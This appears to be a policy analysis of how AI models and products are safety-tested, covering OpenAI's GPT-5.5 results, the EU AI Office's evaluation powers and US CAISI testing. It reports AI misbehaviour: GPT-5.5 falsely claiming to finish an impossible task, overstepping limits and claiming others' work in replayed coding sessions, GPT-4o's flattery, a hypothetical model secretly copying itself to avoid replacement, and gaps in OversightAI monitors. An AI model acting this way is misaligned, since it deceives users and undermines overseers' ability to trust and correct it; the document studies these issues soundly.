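Memory and repeated sessions create another gap. A user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products. A test confined to one session can't measure this tactic, which OpenAI includes in its list of threats for Astra.

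GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows how much the computing budget matters. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good proxies for Pro's and tests Pro separately where it expects a difference. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, experts scored 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below that and Pro scored above it, at 81.67%, though the difference between the two products may be due partly to chance. On a biochemistry test, Pro scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 32%.

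Updates can change a product's behaviour within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, compares successive ChatGPT models on the same set of deliberately difficult conversations. On requests for forbidden sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant failed about 16% of the time at first, 1% after a May update and 3% after a June one. Its replacement, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, failed about 9% of the time. OpenAI ran these tests without filters outside the model, and ChatGPT has an additional filter to stop such content from reaching users. The change in the model may therefore have had little effect on the product.

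The name doesn't always identify the version either. After the August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to the new model in ChatGPT but the July model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user who looked up a July test result would have to know which product it applied to.

OpenAI has less control over products that other firms build with its models. Those firms can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without penalising everyone else. Without it, thousands of people may appear as a single customer account. OpenAI has also arranged for some firms with many security-related users to keep suspicious material for investigation or share information about threats.

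### Harms that appeared in products

Tests for dangerous abilities are not designed to find every serious fault in a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model started flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI gave the main public account of what went wrong in a review published on 2 May 2025. It said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

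The case only partly supports testing products in real use, though it is often cited for that purpose. The fault was in the underlying model, so a suitable test could have found it before release. The trial with real users missed it because people tend to like being flattered. AISI's later work on flattery suggests that an institute could run such a test before release.

The Grok scandal had more to do with the product than with the model. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Other image models could also edit photographs, but Grok was available beside the photographs, with inadequate filters and an immediate audience. Testing how well the model edited images would have revealed little of this risk.

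Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. These bodies have legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack, but they began their investigations after people had been harmed.

### Testing the model or testing it in use

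One argument for testing the underlying model is that a single test covers every product built on it. If a model can't help someone make a weapon even when its safeguards are removed and expert testers try to draw out its full capabilities, a customer-service chatbot based on it shouldn't be able to either. Institutes can test the model before release and don't need to find and test hundreds of products.

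OpenAI gives a related reason for testing its models without outside filters, which is to make sure that the model's own behaviour is acceptable. (In its document on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI calls this version the "base model", although it has had far more than pretraining.)

This argument holds only if the evaluators find the limit of the model's abilities. A capability score is a lower bound, so a product with a better set-up than the test can exceed it. GPT-5.5 Pro's results are a small example of this. A company with a specialised scaffold, good tools and a large budget could get much better results from the model than an institute that had two weeks to test it.

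Critics of this approach argue that safety depends on context. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish a marketer from someone trying to steal a password, so the defence has to come from elsewhere, such as the recipient's email filter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Under the Radar?* (2024) that evaluations alone can't establish whether a model, or an application built on it, is safe for people in real conditions.

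Most published safety benchmarks do little to represent those conditions. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 143 (68%) relied on isolated single-turn exchanges, in which the model answers one message and the test ends. They classified the benchmarks by hand, so they advise treating such counts as indicating trends. Single-turn benchmarks miss harms that develop over a long conversation. AISI's cyber ranges are far more interactive.

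Yu and colleagues also propose weighting test results by how often people make each kind of request:

$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}.$$

The paper's example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm test requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of the conversations and sexual requests 5.93%. The formula gives an exposure of about 1 in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content that doesn't match its formula. The calculation leaves out how serious each harm is and depends on the test requests resembling real ones.

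OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 show a similar gap between difficult tests and ordinary use. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment rules about 18% of the time on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI also took anonymised conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the results. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers might break the harassment rules, a rate about 300 times lower, but warns that this method can be significantly biased.

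Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. To conclude from the answer that an agent would behave well, evaluators must assume that the model acts the same way with a scaffold as without one, and that its behaviour in one situation carries over to others.

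Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the first assumption with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire tells the model this directly and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might find the same fact in one email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a list of files. It would have to recognize that the email matters, and it could act through its tools instead of choosing from a list of answers. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open. Their criticism concerns only what models tend to do, so it doesn't weaken tests of what models can do.

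The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. If the concern is that a model gives people a rare and dangerous ability, testing the underlying model with few safeguards is the right place to start. If the harm depends on who the users are, what the product connects to or how many people see its output, evaluators have to examine the product. The number of users alone can greatly change how much harm a model may do. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate is rough because it relies on assumed patterns of use and an automated judge.

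Testing deployed products also has practical limits. A model may be used in hundreds of products that change often, and many harms become visible only after release. Some ordinary faults are easier to find before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. In 29% of attempts, the model falsely reported that it had completed the task, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. This test required a realistic task but not a finished product.

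### Replaying real work

OpenAI has tried to test models in realistic conditions before release by replaying its staff's coding sessions. It takes a session up to a certain point and lets the new model continue. A simulator supplies the responses the model would have received, because the model might otherwise change real files or contact outside services. When OpenAI asked another model to tell the original session from a simulated one, that model was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

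In the replays, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways. It treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. A test of hacking or biology would have missed all of this. But OpenAI's engineers aren't typical customers, and the company regards the results as evidence mainly about its internal use of the model.

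Replays can also produce different results from live trials. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave unacceptable answers about 10% of the time, compared with 3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in a trial with real users and said it would investigate the difference. Both results could be right, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult, but the trial might also have been too small to detect a rare problem.

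### Government purchasing

The American government has a practical reason to test finished products, because it buys them. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* says the agreement will support USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try and obtain AI tools, including ones for chat, writing code and summarising documents. CAISI will choose benchmarks, interpret the results and run hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

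The GSA's evaluation platform could close part of the gap, since an agency can test the product it intends to use on its own kind of work. As a buyer, the agency can also ask for changes or choose a competitor, which gives it influence that a voluntary tester lacks. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were already using the platform.

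The arrangement has limits as a safety measure. GSA presents faster adoption of AI as a goal alongside security, so the tests also serve to help agencies buy it. A product that summarises documents well for civil servants may still be unsuitable for a teenager in distress, but evaluators have no reason to check for that when testing products for government purchase.

### Monitoring after release

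Rare harms are hard to find before release. If a product causes a particular harm in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 1,000 similar conversations has about a 1% chance of including at least one case, while a million real conversations would include about ten.

Finding those ten is difficult too. Suppose an automated monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag eight of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. This is one reason to use a second, more careful check before anyone blocks an answer or reviews an account.

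A monitor may also miss problems that its designers didn't anticipate. OpenAI tested this on the monitor it uses for its internal coding agents. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. When OpenAI removed the description of a known type of misbehaviour from its instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above. But it rated fewer than half at level 3, and human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4. Reviewers might therefore miss many cases of a new problem that the monitor had detected. OpenAI said it was adding a step to bring unusual lower-rated cases to reviewers' attention.

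Government guidance on monitoring AI systems after release is at an early stage. NIST AI 800-4 describes current practices and problems, based on workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of research. The report doesn't give agencies access to the conversations they would need to monitor.

Developers hold most of those records, and privacy rules limit what they keep. Under some customer agreements, OpenAI doesn't retain data, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation. An outside investigator would lack the same data. Customers can keep their own logs and have OpenAI's alerts about Astra sent directly to their security teams. A purchasing agency that did both could investigate incidents in its own systems without relying entirely on the developer.

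## The European AI Office and evaluation backed by law

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a closed model, and since 2 August 2026 a developer that refuses has risked a large fine. By early December, the Office did not appear to have published any evaluation conducted under this power.

### Models and systems in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Under the definition quoted by IEU Monitoring (2024), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different applications. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. GPT-5.5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, so the legal distinction roughly matches the one between an underlying model and a deployed product.

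The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed who supervises AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the AI Office's new powers over systems began on 2 August. The table combines the accounts in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

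| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system built by the model's own developer, or by a company in the same group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office, with exceptions |
| Other companies' systems | National authorities |
| Systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

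The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the product and the model, and Grok on X because X is a very large platform. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on GPT-5.5, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises only the model inside it. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI in certain regulated products, some high-risk uses, law enforcement and border management.

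### The power to evaluate a model

The current legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's documents and answers aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run evaluations and can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The consolidated text marks no change to this article by the 2026 amendment.

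The article doesn't require the Office to test every new model, and developers have no duty to submit a model for government testing before releasing it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to specify the access it wants and set a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and anything else the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose limits that seriously hamper the test.

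This kind of access would remove several causes of misleadingly low scores. AISI often can't train a model further, but evaluators with the weights could, and they could also reduce the model's refusals themselves. The Commission can also require a developer to turn off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep test questions out of the next model's training data.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers. The upper limit is

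$$\text{maximum fine}=\max(\text{€15 million},\; 0.03\times\text{annual worldwide turnover}).$$

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for the largest developers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Developers do most of the testing under the Act themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how they should do it, but signing is voluntary and they may show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers models with systemic risk. It requires developers to always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; hacking;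 and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. These could cover discrimination, which AISI's Trends Report leaves out.

Under the chapter's standard for elicitation, developers should match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, for instance by training it further or improving its scaffold. They should also guard against sandbagging and test the model with tools like those in the products they expect people to build. The chapter treats 20 working days, including design and analysis, as a sign that evaluators have had enough time for most tests. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 ran for eight days, although preparation and analysis may have added to that.

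Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have looked for an evaluator without success. The weak point of this requirement is the access evaluators get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They add that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

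If a developer plans a change that would undermine its earlier risk assessment, such as further training or new tools, it must reassess the model before releasing the change. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules address the risk that the released version of a model differs from the one tested. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to matter, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement because the full reports go to the AI Office.

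Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The developer of Grok signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and would have to show by other means that its evaluations are adequate.

### What the AI Office had done by December 2026

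The Office began by buying expertise. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported that the Commission invited bids in May 2025 for €9 million of technical help. Five of the six contracts concern particular risks: the four named in the Code, and "sociotechnical" risks. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks for new evaluation tools that only the Commission will hold, so outsiders won't be able to check their validity.

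A group led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and the governance organisation SaferAI. The group will produce risk models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026).

The small number of qualified testers could cause conflicts of interest. When the Commission appoints an independent expert for an Article 92 evaluation, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. If SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 under contract, the Commission would have to consider that contract before appointing it to evaluate an OpenAI model, though the contract would not automatically disqualify SecureBio.

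A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

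The Office first used its new powers to request information from developers, sending the first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

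The Commission is still building its own capacity to run tests. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was setting up secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. In October the Office published plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). In late November it announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks what such evaluators should be free to publish and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their findings.

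The AI Office's published work with the international network in 2025 was voluntary and predates these powers.

### Can a developer refuse?

A developer can legally refuse AISI but not the Commission. Even so, the EU gained access to the strongest hacking models in 2026 through negotiation.

In May, before the powers applied, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without reaching agreement, and AISI had already tested that model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It received Astra about a week after launch, whereas access to Mythos came five months after Anthropic's first announcement, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les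 "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. The Commission did not say whether its new powers had influenced Anthropic.

ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so these tests are not Article 92 evaluations. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agreement also excluded the newer Mythos 5.1, and that American restrictions on foreign access had complicated the talks. A fine gives a company a strong reason to cooperate, but it may not be enough if the company's government forbids the transfer. The Act's rules for models apply to those placed on the EU market, so a developer may be able to avoid the rules by keeping a model off that market.

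The European Commission calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Negotiating first preserves goodwill and avoids lawsuits, but it takes time, and a model may have been replaced before the testers receive it.

### Must anyone act on the results?

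AISI had no power to make OpenAI fix the universal jailbreaks it found in GPT-5.6, but the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

After a bad test result, the Commission still has to decide whether the evidence justifies any of these measures, and the developer can contest the decision. The validity of the tests therefore matters more than in a voluntary system, where a rough result can still start a useful conversation. A developer facing a recall could question the scaffold, the sample size or the realism of a cyber range. Evidence that a model succeeded at a dangerous task would be easier to defend than an estimate of how often it succeeds. A failed attack would also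 be weak evidence that a developer had met its duties.

### Products between two authorities

The amendment narrowed one gap by putting a developer's model and the products the developer builds on it under the same supervisor. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect company premises and interview people when supervising those products. It could therefore study how filters, tools and later updates change ChatGPT's behaviour, in addition to testing the underlying model, GPT-5.5, separately.

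Products that other companies build on a model remain harder to cover. The national authority that oversees the travel company's assistant may know little about the model inside it, and the AI Office may never see the instructions and tools that the travel company added. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, which gives the Office one way to learn of problems that appear only in products.

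The law also doesn't require a safety test for many products. The transparency rules that took effect in August require providers to disclose that their chatbots are AI, but not to test them for flattery or bad advice. High-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, are subject to stricter duties, but the 2026 amendment delayed most of those duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until those dates, the EU will have stronger powers to examine the models than to check many of the uses where they could do harm.

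### Objections to the rules and to their enforcement

Developers have objected mainly to the Code's scope and cost. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. The access rules add to that concern because they cover weights and source code. Outside experts must protect confidential information and have adequate security, but each extra copy or account increases the risk of theft.

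Civil society groups worry more that the Commission will hesitate to use its powers. Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged it in a letter to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to focus its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. SaferAI has a stake in the matter because it is a member of the FAR.AI group, but the staffing figures support her point about priorities.

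The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft access rules for making the Commission's powers clearer. The Commission's willingness to use those powers may depend partly on how the US government reacts. In July 2026, after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

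## American testing since June 2026 and the halt to published results

While the European Commission prepared to use its legal powers over developers, the United States brought more companies into its voluntary testing programme. It then gave security agencies a larger role in testing and told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024, and a spokesperson said those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

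The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can take part, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators could use secret information about weapons or hacking methods.

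By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It has published long reports on only a few models, including the two it tested with AISI in 2024 and several Chinese ones. The total is also a poor measure of how thorough the work was, since some evaluations take days and others weeks.

The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website, Reuters reported (carried in Republic World, *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*). White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI, according to the Wall Street Journal (reprinted in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). In July, two sources told Transformer that CAISI was still evaluating frontier models (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

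### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three bodies 60 days to set up a new testing process: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

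The process applies to "covered frontier models", which the order doesn't define numerically. The agencies must develop a classified way to measure advanced hacking ability and decide how capable a model has to be to count as covered. The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can estimate from its own records whether it has passed the EU's training threshold, but not whether the NSA will designate its model.

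Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to share a covered model with other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later than the partners do, so the window may end before public release, though press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

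BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. Trump rejected the draft over concerns that it would hold back innovation. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, dropped his opposition once the period was 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

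The new process overlaps with CAISI's work but covers fewer risks:

| | CAISI's agreements | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director designates models |
| Risks | Hacking, biology, chemistry and other national security concerns | Advanced hacking ability |
| Models | Those of developers with agreements | Those above a classified threshold |
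| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Duty to take part | None | None |

The order would not cover a model that could help a beginner make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking, though CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. The classified tests therefore cover too few risks to be a good general safety check, however well they measure hacking.

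The order also leaves open what happens if the agencies haven't finished after 30 days, or if they disagree with the developer about a fix. According to the Brennan Center, a developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might expect legal or financial retaliation. The law firm McDermott warns in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the voluntary process could become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company.

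The government soon restricted two models without using the new process. On 12 June, before the agencies had had time to set up the classified tests, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

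### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies a few days later. It did not plan to publish the document, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that were not briefed might therefore have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted.

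On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of how it restricts access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the reviews. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that models should be rigorously tested, but that the public can't trust a process it knows nothing about. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson replied that the administration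 would not "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. It cited grounds including national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of documents that came with the refusal. The list includes the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model.

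The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, about five weeks before the framework, so the government seems to have approved partners and treated at least one model as covered before it finished writing the rules. The list doesn't include the model's name or results.

### The instruction to stop publishing

In the week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. They said this was because the government was still implementing the order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The White House did not publicly explain why implementing the order required CAISI to stop publishing. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

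Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI has an interest in this, since a civilian agency that knows the company well may be easier to deal with than the NSA. But CAISI had also built expertise that a new group would have to replace.

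On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science office asking them to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models through its work on DeepSeek.

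### What the halt covered

The administration has not published the instruction, so its scope has to be inferred from what CAISI did next. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published a 21-page assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that described its methods. Six days later, it published the joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3. But in November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

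| CAISI's work | After the instruction in June |
|---|---|
| Tests of American models before release | Continued, without published reports |
| Assessments of Chinese models | Two published in July; publication had stopped by November |
| Guidance on testing methods and security | Continued, including advice on AI incidents in October |

The halt may have applied only to American models, or officials may have made exceptions for the two Chinese models in the July reports. Either explanation fits the administration's interests, because the reports showed American models ahead and did not depend on a developer's confidential access. The first is a weaker explanation of why assessments of Chinese models also stopped, unless CAISI had nothing new to publish.

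The halt did not keep every result on an American model secret either. CAISI published hacking scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview as comparisons in its GLM-5.2 assessment. Companies can also describe CAISI's findings in their own documents, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. But the public could no longer expect CAISI to report a new American model's results on its own initiative, with enough detail for readers to judge them.

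CAISI had seldom published results for American models since 2024, so the instruction made its common practice a rule. It also put CAISI's active series of reports on Chinese models in doubt.

### Leadership and independence

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

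Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think access to the president's staff could bring the centre more prominence and money. The account gives no example of anyone changing a test result, so it is evidence of a risk to CAISI's independence but not of actual interference.

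Money also limits the centre. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that. Either comparison puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million. A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law, making the centre harder for a future administration to abolish.

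CAISI and the NSA have good reasons to look for hidden loyalty to a foreign government or an AI company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that they have less reason to look for a model that secretly favours the administration they work for. More money would not remove this conflict of interest. If every government test is classified and every tester belongs to the executive branch, nobody outside would notice if they didn't test for loyalty to the administration.

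### What secrecy does to validity

Secrecy can make a test more valid by keeping its questions out of training data. Suppose a model can solve a share $p$ of the tasks by its own ability, a share $c$ of the answers has leaked at random, and the model gets all the leaked ones right. Its score is then

$$s = p + c\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 40\%$ and $c = 30\%$, the model scores 58%. If the threshold were 50%, the government would wrongly designate this model as covered. Developers who knew the exact tasks and the threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

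There are also good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed report on a working attack could help criminals before the developer fixes the flaw. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the framework's main use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence. A government would naturally keep that advantage private. But a test designed for this purpose doesn't certify that a model is safe for the public, and the article notes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

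Without published results, outsiders can't look for mistakes in the testing. They can't tell whether the testers gave a model a suitable scaffold, read the transcripts for cheating or checked the tasks' difficulty against human experts. The token budget alone could determine the outcome. AISI estimated the frontier time horizon in hacking at about 2 hours with its smaller budget and 14 with its larger one, so the same models could fall on either side of an eight-hour threshold.

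Classified tests can still have internal checks. The NSA could ask CAISI to repeat its measurements, or let specialists with security clearance examine the methods. Without published information, the public cannot know whether it has done either.

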